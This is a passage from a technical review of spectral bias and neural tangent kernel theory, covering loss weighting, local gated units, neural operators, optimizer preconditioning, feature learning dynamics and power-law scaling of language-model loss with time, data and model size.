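For the target sin 4πx and a network of 100 hidden units, the computed boundary weight was about 100. After 40,000 steps, the relative error was 0.0016, compared with 0.24 without weighting. When the researchers tried weights from 1 to 500 by hand, the error fell until the weight reached about 100 and then fluctuated. They also trained a deeper network on a vibrating string, with separate terms for position, initial velocity and the wave equation, and updated the weights every 1,000 steps. Their theorem did not apply there,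 because the kernel changed early in training and the optimizer was Adam, but the relative error still fell from 0.45 to 0.0017.

A large boundary weight probably causes instability by raising the top eigenvalue towards the step-size limit. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the weighted kernel may have imaginary eigenvalues, but this is impossible. The weighted kernel is a product KD, where D is diagonal and positive, so it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix D^½KD^½, which are real and nonnegative.

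The weights balance the terms of the loss but do not change the spread of eigenvalues within each term. The method therefore does not remove spectral bias, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

A bias towards smooth functions can help when the true solution is smooth. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find functions that describe correlations in certain physical theories. The loss contained one known value and a symmetry equation linking the function's values at z and 1 − z, and they built the function's behaviour near the ends of the interval into the network. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the trained networks came within a few percent of the physical solution in every example, apparently because that solution is among the smoothest. ReLU networks gave less smooth functions and worse results.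 The method would presumably fail if the true solution were rough, and the loss would not reveal the failure.

### Local features

Random frequencies change the network's input, but one can also change the hidden units. *Why shallow networks struggle to approximate and learn high frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a network on an interval that sums fixed ramps max(0, x − b) with different starting points b and trains only the output weights. It shows that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴. This is steeper than the 1/k² on the circle, where the hidden layer was trained, because the kernel here is smoother, with a |x − x′|³ term instead of a sharp corner.

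The spectrum is so steep that rounding errors matter as well as training time. A computer cannot reliably resolve eigenvalues smaller than the largest eigenvalue times the relative precision of its arithmetic. We estimate from the eigenvalue formula that about 40 modes remain usable in single precision and fewer than 6,000 in double precision. Adding data or units does not improve the fit beyond these limits.

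The ramps cause this because they overlap almost everywhere and are nearly identical. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplies each ramp by a gate, a triangular window that is zero outside a short stretch of the interval. Each gated unit then overlaps only with units in its own and neighbouring windows. For ordinary regression without gates, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as the fourth power of the number of units, but with gates it stays bounded as windows are added. The limit is about 34 with one ramp per window, 190 with two and more than 9,000 with four, so it is better to add windows than to add ramps to each window.

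Dolean trained both kinds of network on a sum of ten sine waves and measured when each wave reached 90% of its final amplitude. The last wave to get there took 190,000 times as long as the first without gates, and 4.5 times as long with them. This comparison slightly favors the gated network, because the ungated one had too few units to represent the highest-frequency wave at more than 58% of its amplitude. The gates still helped when all parameters were trainable. The gated network learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps, while the ungated one, given the same amount of training, learned only the lowest-frequency wave.

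The result changes when the same units solve a Poisson equation. Dolean uses the energy loss ½∫(u′)² − ∫fu, which the solution of −u″ = f minimizes. Because this loss depends on the slope of u, it weights the error in a wave of frequency k by k². If the gates have made the network learn all frequencies at nearly the same speed in ordinary regression, the k² weighting makes the lowest frequency the slowest. In the experiment, the lowest frequency took 11 times as long as the fastest, close to the predicted 10.5. Without gates, the ratio was only 2.2, so an architecture that nearly removes spectral bias for one loss can make it worse for another.

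### Neural operators and a misleading measure of bias

A physics-informed network solves one equation for one forcing f, whereas a neural operator is trained on many forcing-solution pairs to map any forcing to its solution. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) studied spectral bias in neural operators for the Poisson equation on a grid of 128 points.

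The simplest operator is a single matrix M with output Mf. If the amplitudes of the sine waves in the training forcings are independent, with variance s_k² at frequency k, gradient descent reduces the matrix's error on wave k as exp(−s_k²t). The rate depends on how strongly the training forcings contain that wave, not on the Poisson equation. With smooth forcings, where s_k² = 1/k⁴, frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1, while white forcings contain all frequencies equally, so the matrix learns them all at the same rate.

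Nonlinear networks behaved differently. Ainslie and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four layers of 512 units, and its remaining error was almost the same at all but the lowest frequencies. The errors at the higher frequencies also reached their final level at about the same training step. However, researchers usually report relative error, which grows with frequency in this case because the true solution has smaller amplitudes at higher frequencies. Suppose the error is 0.001 at every frequency and the solution has amplitude 1/k⁴. The relative error is then 0.1% at k = 1, 8% at k = 3 and 63% at k = 5, and it exceeds 100% from k = 6 onwards. The absolute error is the same everywhere, but the rising relative error makes it look as if the network failed to learn high frequencies.

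The kernel explains both the size and the shape of this error. It couples every grid point of every training example to all the others, and most of the remaining error lay along its eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. With white forcings, 60% of the squared error was in directions where the error shrinks by less than 0.001% per step. Another 12,000 steps would remove at most about 11% of the error in those directions. These slow directions disappeared from the calculation when Ainslie and colleagues ignored the coupling between different examples, because they came from the conflict between examples that share the same weights.

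In the fully connected networks, the eigenvectors were as spread out as random directions, each covering about 43 sine waves, so the remaining error was spread evenly over the frequencies. Each layer of a linear Fourier neural operator multiplies each sine wave by its own learned weights. When the forcings were smooth, this operator's eigenvectors were single sine waves, so each frequency had its own learning rate, and high frequencies were learned most slowly.

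This agrees with the general theory, but Ainslie and colleagues measured the kernel at the end of training, so it can explain the remaining error but could not have predicted it. They also tested only one equation in one dimension.

### How the optimizer changes the order

Everything so far about learning rates assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Many optimizers first multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients at the training inputs, so that K = JJᵀ. Then

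dθ/dt = −PJᵀ(u − y) and du/dt = −JPJᵀ(u − y).

The eigenvalues of JPJᵀ replace those of the NTK. A different operator can even reverse the order in which frequencies converge, as in the Jacobi method. Its update contains the matrix of the Poisson equation, whose largest eigenvalues belong to the highest-frequency waves.

Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss to choose P. For instance, P = (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹ makes JPJᵀ equal to K(K + μI)⁻¹, which gives the damped rates λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) from the earlier example with two modes. With a fixed kernel, the network still ends at the same function as with plain gradient descent, because each step remains a combination of the training gradients. It also fits the noise in the slow modes sooner, which leaves less time to stop training before that happens.

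Inverting such a matrix takes a lot of computation for a large network. Dolean compares how well three approximations that need less computation work for the gated Poisson problem. The table below gives the predicted ratio between the fastest and slowest frequencies for 64 windows with one ramp each.

| Preconditioner | Ratio of learning rates |
|---|---|
| None | 441 |
| Interactions within each window only | 441 |
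| Neighbouring windows, treated as a closed ring | 4.5 |
| Neighbouring windows, same pattern throughout | 1 |

With one ramp per window, the preconditioner in the second row is a diagonal matrix with nearly equal entries. It speeds up all frequencies by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In theory, the preconditioner in the last row removes the dependence on frequency completely. In training with 31 windows and two ramps in each, it reduced the measured ratio from 11 to 4.4, and the remaining dependence on frequency was due to the ends of the interval. Dolean also cites 2026 experiments by Khodakarami and colleagues, in which optimizers that use curvature changed the order of learning in physics-informed networks, while changes to the architecture alone did not.

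Adam's preconditioner is diagonal as well. It divides each parameter's gradient by √s + ε, where s is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. This evens out the learning rates if each mode depends on its own parameter. In most networks a mode depends on many parameters, so rescaling them separately may not help.

This rescaling fades late in training. Once √s is much smaller than ε, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with a larger step size. In the nonlinear operators of Ainslie and colleagues, √s had fallen below ε for 93.5% to 99.9% of the parameters by the end of training. The training data then determined the order of the eigenvalues again, and the operators learned slowly in directions that the forcings rarely contained. With a fixed P, Adam would also converge to a different function than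 gradient descent would, the kernel regression solution with the kernel ∇f(x)ᵀP∇f(x′). The choice of optimizer can therefore affect the test loss as well as the training time.

Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices, writes the gradient of a matrix as a sum of perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the strengths to about 1 instead of using a fixed preconditioner. If the matrix M that learns the Poisson problem starts at zero, its error on wave k is proportional to about 1/k² and the gradient for that wave to s_k²/k². With smooth forcings, plain gradient descent needs 10,000 times as many steps for frequency 10 as for frequency 1. Muon moves both frequencies by the same amount per step, whatever s_k² is, so frequency 10, which starts with a hundredth of the error, needs only about a hundredth as many steps as frequency 1.

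This calculation assumes exact gradients and omits Muon's momentum. With small random batches, the weak directions of the gradient may be mostly noise, which Muon would amplify along with the signal. In a network with several layers, the singular directions of each weight matrix need not match the eigenvectors of the kernel, so we can't use the calculation to predict which modes such a network would learn first.

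## Networks whose kernel changes during training

In many practical networks, the kernel K changes along with the weights, although most of the predictions so far assume that it keeps its initial value. The equation du/dt = −K(u − y) still holds at every moment, so the modes with the largest eigenvalues of the current kernel still shrink fastest. But the initial spectrum no longer determines the whole training curve.

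### One mode of a deep linear network

The simplest network whose kernel changes during training is a deep linear network, which has no activation function and multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. With two matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. The network can represent only linear functions of x, but its output contains products of weights, so its gradients and its NTK change as it learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training of such networks for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

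They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs one direction of the input with one direction of the output, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated. If the initial weights keep the modes separate, two numbers describe each mode: the weight a from the input direction to the hidden layer, and the weight b from there to the output direction. The loss for the mode is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent gives

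da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

By the product rule, the learned strength u = ab obeys

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

The factor a² + b² is the NTK of this mode, because the derivatives of u with respect to a and b are b and a. If it stayed fixed, the gap s − u would shrink exponentially. But the two equations keep a² − b² constant, so if a and b start out small and equal, they stay equal and the kernel is 2u. This gives

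du/dt = 2u(s − u), with the solution u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st)].

The kernel grows in proportion to what the network has already learned. Progress is slow at first because u is small and slow at the end because s − u is small, so the curve is S-shaped. The table shows the learned share u/s for two modes that both start at u₀ = 0.001.

| Time t | Strong mode, s = 1 | Weak mode, s = 0.1 |
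|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3.5 | 52% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 23 | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 97% |

Under exponential decay, each mode progresses fastest at the start. Here the loss barely changes at first, then drops, levels off while the weak mode is still tiny, and drops again.

When the kernel changes during training, the network still learns the strongest mode first, but the strongest mode is now the one that makes up more of the target, and it trains faster. The initial kernel has the same value, 0.002, in both modes. If it stayed fixed, the network would learn both at the same speed and would need until about t = 2,300 to reduce either gap to 1%, because under the exponential law the size of a mode doesn't affect the fraction that remains.

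The solution requires whitened inputs and special initial weights. Saxe and colleagues tested how well it holds without the special weights by training networks from small random weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns, each with 1,000 output features. The solution was a good approximation for linear networks and for a network with tanh units, although Saxe and colleagues expect the agreement in nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

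### Learning times and the square root of the eigenvalue

The same calculation works for an input coordinate with variance γ. Let the target be c times that coordinate after we rescale it to variance 1, and let m be the coefficient the network has learned. The correlation strength is then s = c√γ, and

dm/dt = 2√γ m(c − m) with a moving kernel,

dm/dt = γ(a₀² + b₀²)(c − m) with a fixed one.

The eigenvalue λ of this mode is proportional to γ. For targets of equal size, the learning time is therefore proportional to 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor, if the kernel changes during training, and to 1/λ if it stays fixed.

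*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* reports the same exponent for nonlinear networks. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, 8,192 units wide, in the feature-learning regime. Each network's target was a single Hermite polynomial of the kind that approximates the kernel's eigenfunctions. The inputs were 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors or CIFAR-5m images, freshly sampled at every step. The researchers multiplied the step size by the number of steps it took for the error, averaged over recent batches, to fall to 0.1.

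The time the network took to learn a polynomial scaled as λ^(−1/2), where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue that the Hermite formula predicts for the NTK before training. If one polynomial's eigenvalue is a hundredth of another's, the network needs about ten times as long to learn it, compared with a hundred times as long with a fixed kernel.

Karkada and colleagues divided the network's output by a constant to move between regimes. Making the output much larger produced lazy training, and the exponent changed from ½ to 1, as the fixed-kernel theory predicts. Making it much smaller gave an exponent of about 0.4, which they suspect would vary with other settings. The value ½ did not change with the width, depth, step size, batch size or input covariance.

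The initial spectrum therefore still ranks these targets by difficulty, even though the kernel changes during training. Unlike the exponential law, the prediction gives only the ratio between two learning times. The constant prefactor must be measured, and it depended on depth.

Each network also learned one polynomial at a time, and all the polynomials had the same size. A real target has many components of different sizes. In the linear network, the time to learn a component scales as 1/(c√λ), so a component with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue but twenty times its coefficient would be learned first. A fixed kernel would never produce that order. If the same holds in nonlinear networks, ranking the components of a real target by learning time requires their coefficients as well as their eigenvalues.

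### Kernels measured during training

In the linear network, the kernel grows along the modes that make up the target. Measurements on image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) first studied a task they could plot, training a network with six layers of 256 units to tell whether a point in a square lay inside a central disk. After some training, some of the top eigenfunctions of the network's empirical NTK traced the edge of the disk. The 20th eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2% within 2,000 steps.

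Baratin and colleagues then followed the kernel of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10. For a batch of 100 images and ten classes, the kernel matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network classified all its training images correctly, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold, and the large eigenvalues had grown faster than the small ones. The researchers measured this spread with the effective rank, which equals r if r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The effective rank dropped below 10% of its initial value early in training, and the 40 largest eigenvalues then made up more than 70% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

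The kernel also became more similar to the matrix that records which images share a label. This makes spectral bias reinforce itself. As gradient descent moves the outputs, mostly along the top eigenfunctions, functions related to the labels become top eigenfunctions and train even faster. Adding 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones made the kernel align faster and more strongly with the labels of the ordinary digits. All these networks trained with cross-entropy loss, so the measurements describe how the kernel changes but do not test a formula for the loss.

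Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested when the kernel becomes useful during training. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then switched at various times to training only the network's linear approximation around its weights at that point, which keeps the kernel fixed from then on. Switching after three or four passes through the data gave a final error at least three times lower than using the initial kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes worked as well as training the full network to the end.

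These numbers probably overstate how good the kernel itself had become. The linear approximation starts from the network's current output, so part of its accuracy comes from what the network had already learned. An approximation around the final weights would match the trained network trivially, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, discard the network's output and fit the data from zero with the kernel alone. Kernels taken from fully trained networks still matched those networks on both training images and new ones.

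The two groups also describe the speed of the change differently, but both descriptions can be true. Fort and colleagues found that the kernel matrix changed rapidly for two or three passes and then at a slow, constant speed, even when they never lowered the step size. Vyas and colleagues plotted, on logarithmic axes, the error of regression with the current kernel. This error stayed level for the first 140 batches, about half a pass, and then fell along a straight line until the network had nearly fitted its training set. If an error falls as 1/√t, it halves between passes 1 and 4 and halves again between passes 4 and 16. This looks like an abrupt slowdown on ordinary axes and a straight line on logarithmic axes. The second measurement therefore doesn't support treating the kernel as finished changing after a few passes.

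### Silent alignment and the final kernel

In some networks the kernel takes its final shape before the loss has fallen noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment and derive it for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and small initial weights of size σ. Let the target be s(β · x), where β has length 1. As long as the output is close to zero, the residual is just the target, and gradient descent strengthens only the part of the first layer that lies along β. After a time of about 1/s, the kernel is proportional to

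x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′).

Its eigenvalue in the direction β is twice the eigenvalue in every other direction. For a network with L layers, the ratio is L.

The loss starts to fall only around t = (1/s) ln(s/σ²). For s = 1 and σ = 0.001, the kernel has its shape by about t = 1, while the loss waits until about t = 14. From then on the kernel grows only in scale, so K(t) = g(t)K∞ and

du/dt = −g(t)K∞(u − y).

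If we measure time by the accumulated value of g, this is the fixed-kernel equation again. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change the function that regression without a ridge finds, so the trained network ends up at the kernel regression solution for its final kernel. The growth of g affects only the timing and produces the S-shaped curve.

A linear network is a weak test of this conclusion, because regression with the kernel from any point in training gives the same final function. The ReLU experiments are more informative. When a two-layer network was trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1, its kernel aligned with the labels by about t = 50, before the loss began to fall near t = 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on new digits, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

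Whitening is a serious restriction because it removes the differences in variance that give image kernels much of their spectrum. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the first layer initially turns towards Σβ and has to turn back towards β while the loss is falling. On CIFAR-10, the final kernel matched the network less closely the further the images were from white, although it still matched much better than the initial kernel did. In networks with three or more layers, the alignment time and the learning time grow at the same rate when σ shrinks, so small weights no longer guarantee a wide gap between the two. Alignment still came first in the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues.

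The final kernel is more useful for explaining the result of training than for predicting it. We can compute it only after training the network, when we could measure the test loss directly. It also contains information about the function the network learned. In the extreme case K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), where f is the trained network, kernel regression recovers f from a single example, however many examples the network needed to learn it. The formula for test loss also assumes that the kernel does not depend on the training set, but the final kernel depends on the training labels.

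For a linear network with whitened inputs, the target determines the final kernel, so we can write it down before training. Nobody has a comparable formula for image classifiers.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

The initial kernel's predictions are most misleading when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target g(w · x) depends on a single direction w and contains parts of degree 2 and degree 4. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions equally, so it must learn each part of the target along with all the other harmonics of the same degree. There are 5,049 harmonics of degree 2 and about 4.4 million of degree 4. With this kernel, the test loss therefore falls by the contribution of the degree-2 part at several thousand training examples, then stays level until there are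 millions.

A network that finds w has only a function of one variable left to learn. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) proves that this can work for polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions in d dimensions. A two-layer network takes one large gradient step on its hidden weights and then trains only its output weights. The number of examples it needs is of order

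d²r + d rᵖ,

apart from logarithms and a factor for how visible the relevant directions are. A kernel needs a number of order dᵖ. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, the two expressions are about 10,000 and 100 million, or 4 million if we count the harmonics exactly. The number of hidden units needed grows with r and p but, apart from logarithms, not with d.

The d² term comes from comparing the signal in the gradient with its noise. A randomly oriented weight vector of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d along w. The degree-2 part of the target moves the weight vector towards w by an amount proportional to this component. Estimating the gradient from n random examples adds noise of total length about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than d².

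The method fails when the target has no degree-2 part, because a hidden unit then receives no such push and the guarantee no longer applies. In the extreme case of learning parity from Gaussian initial weights, training the hidden layer does not help at all.

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) studies inputs made up of groups of coordinates with different variances, and finds that kernels do comparatively well if the inputs vary most in the directions on which the target depends. We can estimate the effect from the Hermite eigenvalues, since the eigenvalue for a product of three coordinates scales with the product of their variances. Suppose the target is a cubic function of 10 out of 1,000 coordinates. If all the variances are equal, each relevant coordinate has 1/1,000 of the total variance, and the kernel needs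 on the order of 1,000³ (a billion) examples. If the relevant coordinates have a hundred times the variance of the others, each has about 1/20 of the total, and the number drops to around 20³, or 8,000. A network's advantage over its initial kernel therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the target.

### Learning curves for real images

The predictions for CIFAR-10 and MNIST in earlier sections came mostly from kernel regression or from networks close to the lazy regime. Vyas and colleagues compared ordinary networks with the networks' own kernels as the training set size n grew. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, and its kernels, on the dog and horse images from CIFAR-5m, using squared loss and the same optimizer settings. The share of misclassified test images fell roughly as n^(−β) for the network and for each kernel. The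 last column of the table gives the factor by which the training set must grow to halve that share.

| Model | Exponent β | Growth in data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Final kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Final kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

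Someone who used the infinite-width kernel to estimate how many images to collect would therefore overestimate the number, and the overestimate would grow with the accuracy required. The network still outperformed the kernel when the researchers changed the width to 16 or 1,024 channels (exponents 0.276 and 0.279), replaced small batches with the full training set (0.294) or left out momentum (0.310).

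The final kernels' low exponents should be interpreted with care, because a kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images already contains much of what can be learned from those images. Its error is therefore low even for small n and has less room to fall. This kernel had a lower error than the one from 16,000 images, even though its exponent was slightly smaller. Vyas and colleagues tested more directly whether the kernel keeps improving by always fitting 500 images, but with kernels from networks trained on up to 1,024,000. The error kept falling over the whole range. Because each training set size produces a different kernel, no single kernel, even a trained one, accounts for the network's learning curve.

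The evidence comes from two fairly easy image tasks. The other task is to decide whether a digit in a photographed house number is even or odd. The results are also reported as classification error, which the test-loss formula does not directly predict. But the comparison is fair in that the network and the kernels become identical at infinite width. With 4,000 training images, widening the network at first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

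### What determines whether the kernel moves

The output multiplier controls the regime most directly. In the 200-unit example of Simon and colleagues, training was lazy with a multiplier of 30 but not with 0.1. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output is α(ab − 1), where α is the multiplier, and both weights start at 1, so the initial output is zero. To fit a target of 1, ab has to reach 1 + 1/α. With α = 30, ab has to reach 1.033, so each weight grows by 1.7% and the kernel, α²(a² + b²), grows by 3.3%. With α = 0.1, ab has to reach 11, so each weight more than triples and the kernel becomes eleven times as large.

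Shrinking the initial weights also makes the kernel change faster relative to the loss. For a network with L layers and initial weights of scale σ, Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the relative rate of change of the gradients exceeds that of the loss by a factor of order σ^(−L). Reducing the initial weights of a three-layer network tenfold thus raises this factor about a thousandfold.

According to a review by Lavie and colleagues, the regime of an infinitely wide network depends on how its width relates to the initial scale and the step size. Even with the 1/√m scaling that makes infinitely wide networks lazy, a finite network matches its kernel only if its width is much larger than the number of training examples. Vyas and colleagues note that practical networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have units per layer, which is why 1,024 channels were not enough to match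 the kernel.

Changing the step size alone can change the training regime. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a two-layer network of 1,500 units on 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The target depended mainly on one direction, and every run began from the same weights.

| Training method | Step size | Test error | Spectrum after training |
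|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | One eigenvalue far above the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large eigenvalues |
| Regression with the initial kernel | none | 0.319 | Unchanged |

With large steps, the eigenvector of the new top eigenvalue lined up with the target, so the network had found the relevant direction. With small steps, the network did slightly worse than its own initial kernel. Adam gave the lowest error and the largest change in the spectrum, but Wang and colleagues also produced spectra with many large eigenvalues in networks that generalized poorly, so the shape of the spectrum alone is not a reliable sign of useful features. Step size also mattered in other experiments. In VGG19, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.003 left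 the effective rank about three times higher after the initial drop. In the dog and horse experiment, the network's exponent was 0.333 with three times the usual step size and 0.262 with a tenth of it.

Large steps can also lower the kernel's eigenvalues, which can let training converge at a step size too large for the initial kernel. For example, a model with output ab, a target of 0, and starting weights a = 2 and b = 0.5 has the kernel K = a² + b² = 4.25. With a step size of η = 0.5, ηK is 2.125, above the stability limit of 2. If the kernel were fixed, the output would go from 1 to −1.125 and then to 1.27, growing in size at every step. In the actual model, the first step changes the weights to 1.75 and −0.5. The output is then −0.875 and the kernel is 3.31, so ηK is below the limit. The next step brings the output to 0.41, and training converges.

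### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a new task. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests language models stay close to the lazy regime during this stage, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025). This fits the discussion above. A pretrained model already has features that suit many language tasks, so small changes in its weights may be enough to fit a new one.

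If the kernel stays nearly fixed during fine-tuning, the decay law applies for squared loss, with the pretrained model's empirical NTK in place of the initial one. This kernel can be computed before fine-tuning, so unlike the final kernel, it can be used to make predictions in advance. Wei and colleagues tested such kernels on pretrained image networks and found that training the whole network still gave a lower error than kernel regression.

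The 2023 experiments are limited to small sets of labelled examples and to tasks phrased as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model already does. Longer training, larger steps or a task that needs new features could change the kernel. Language models are also usually trained with cross-entropy loss and Adam, and the exponential decay law covers neither. A nearly fixed kernel during fine-tuning does not show that pretraining is lazy, because the pretrained kernel is an input to the theory and cannot be derived within it from the architecture and the text.

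## Language models and power-law scaling of the loss

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. As developers make such models larger or train them for longer, the test loss falls smoothly and roughly follows

L ≈ L∞ + A t^(−p) + B N^(−q).

Here t is the number of training steps, N the number of parameters, and L∞ the loss that would remain with unlimited training and parameters. The loss follows a similar law in the amount of training text. Developers fit these scaling laws to small training runs and extrapolate them to decide how large a model to train and for how long. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws from theory as an important open direction in the field.

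With a fixed kernel, every mode decays exponentially, but a sum over many modes with very different decay rates can follow a power law.

### From power-law spectra to exponents

Suppose that the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−b) with b > 1 and that the target has power vᵢ² = i^(−a) in mode i, with a > 1. With unlimited data, the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t by time t. These are the first m = t^(1/b) modes, and the loss is the power in the rest:

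Σᵢ>ₘ i^(−a) ≈ m^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), which falls as t^(−(a−1)/b).

Now train to the end on n examples, without ridge or noise. The learnabilities add up to n, so the number of mostly learned modes is proportional to n, and the threshold κ falls as n^(−b). The unlearned modes then contribute an error of order n^(−(a−1)). The learned modes also contribute a little, because even the top mode keeps an unlearned fraction of about κ/λ₁, whose square falls as n^(−2b). The overfitting factor E₀ tends to the constant b, so it does not affect the exponent. The slower of the two terms determines the test loss for large n, which therefore falls as

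n^(−min(a−1, 2b)).

The second term matters only if a exceeds 2b + 1. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, note that natural data rarely meet this condition. The scaling of the loss with training time has no such second term, because the error in a learned mode decays exponentially.

For a = b = 2, the exponents are 1/2 for time and 1 for data. Replacing the sums by integrals gives a loss of about 0.63/√t with unlimited data and 2.5/n after full training on n examples. (The earlier comparison of fresh and repeated data used this spectrum with a ridge in place of early stopping, which gives 0.79/√t.)

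| Target loss | Training time, unlimited data | Examples, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 3,900 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 390,000 | 2,500 |

Each tenfold reduction in the loss takes ten times the data but a hundred times the training time.

In the image kernels that Wei and colleagues measured, the data exponent was indeed close to a − 1. With pretraining, the exponent was 0.124 and a − 1 was 0.13. Without pretraining, the exponent was 0.014 and a − 1 was 0.02.

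### Model size as a cutoff

A network with N parameters has an empirical NTK with at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so a lazy network can learn at most N independent functions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) uses this limit to explain how model size affects the loss. In its linear model, the target is a random combination of a large pool of features, and the learner has only N features built from that pool. With unlimited data, the learner recovers roughly the top N modes and misses the rest. The loss then falls with N at the same rate as it falls with the number of training examples n in a very large model.

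The two exponents are equal because features and examples play symmetrical roles in a linear model. All the information available to the learner is in a table with one row per example and one column per feature, and the table's rank cannot exceed either the number of examples or the number of features. Swapping the rows and columns turns a shortage of examples into a shortage of features.

Bahri and colleagues call this case resolution-limited. They contrast it with a variance-limited case, in which one resource is scarce and fixed while the other is plentiful. For instance, when a very wide network trains on a few hundred examples, the difference between its loss and the infinite-width loss shrinks as 1/width. This exponent of 1 comes from averaging out random fluctuations and does not depend on the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for several architectures, datasets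 and losses.

The spectrum also depends on the number d of dimensions in which the data vary. If a kernel has s derivatives, its i-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as i^(−(1+s/d)), and typical kernels come close to this limit. With more dimensions, the spectrum is therefore flatter and the loss improves more slowly. The ReLU kernels on the circle and the ordinary sphere fit the pattern with s = 1, since their eigenvalues fall as i^(−2) and i^(−1.5) when we count every mode separately.

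When Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks, the exponent for data was close to 4/d. With d = 4, doubling the data would halve the loss, but with d = 40, halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data. The relation was less clear for standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader classes left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it strongly. In the spectral account, the unchanged exponent would mean that merging classes changes the target's total power in the slow modes but hardly changes a.

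### Time, data and size in one model

The 2024 model of Bordelon and colleagues combines the three limits. It starts from the eigenfunctions of the infinitely wide network and gives the learner N random mixtures of them, which represent the features of a finite lazy network. Functions with large eigenvalues dominate the mixtures, so N of them suffice to recover roughly the first N modes. Gradient descent then fits n examples for a time t. Up to constant factors, the number of modes learned is the smallest of

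t^(1/b), n and N,

and the loss is the power in the remaining modes. For a ≤ 2b + 1, the exponents are therefore (a − 1)/b for time and a − 1 for both data and size. If every step uses fresh examples, only time and size limit the loss.

This gives a rule for dividing a computing budget. The cost of training is proportional to C = Nt. Compute is wasted if the network is large enough to represent modes that it has no time to learn, or trains long after it has learned every mode it can represent. The best choice balances the two limits, so t should grow as N^b:

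N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), L ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)).

For a = b = 2, the best use of a thousand times more compute is to train a network ten times larger for a hundred times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of ten. Training several networks and averaging their outputs reduces the loss less for the same compute, because all the networks miss the same slow modes.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the model on residual networks that separated animals from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M images. The initial NTK had b ≈ 2.0, and the power left after the first i modes fell as i^(−0.15), so a ≈ 1.15. With these values, the model predicts that the loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05). Linearized versions of the networks followed this prediction very well, but the ordinary networks improved much faster.

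### When feature learning changes the exponent

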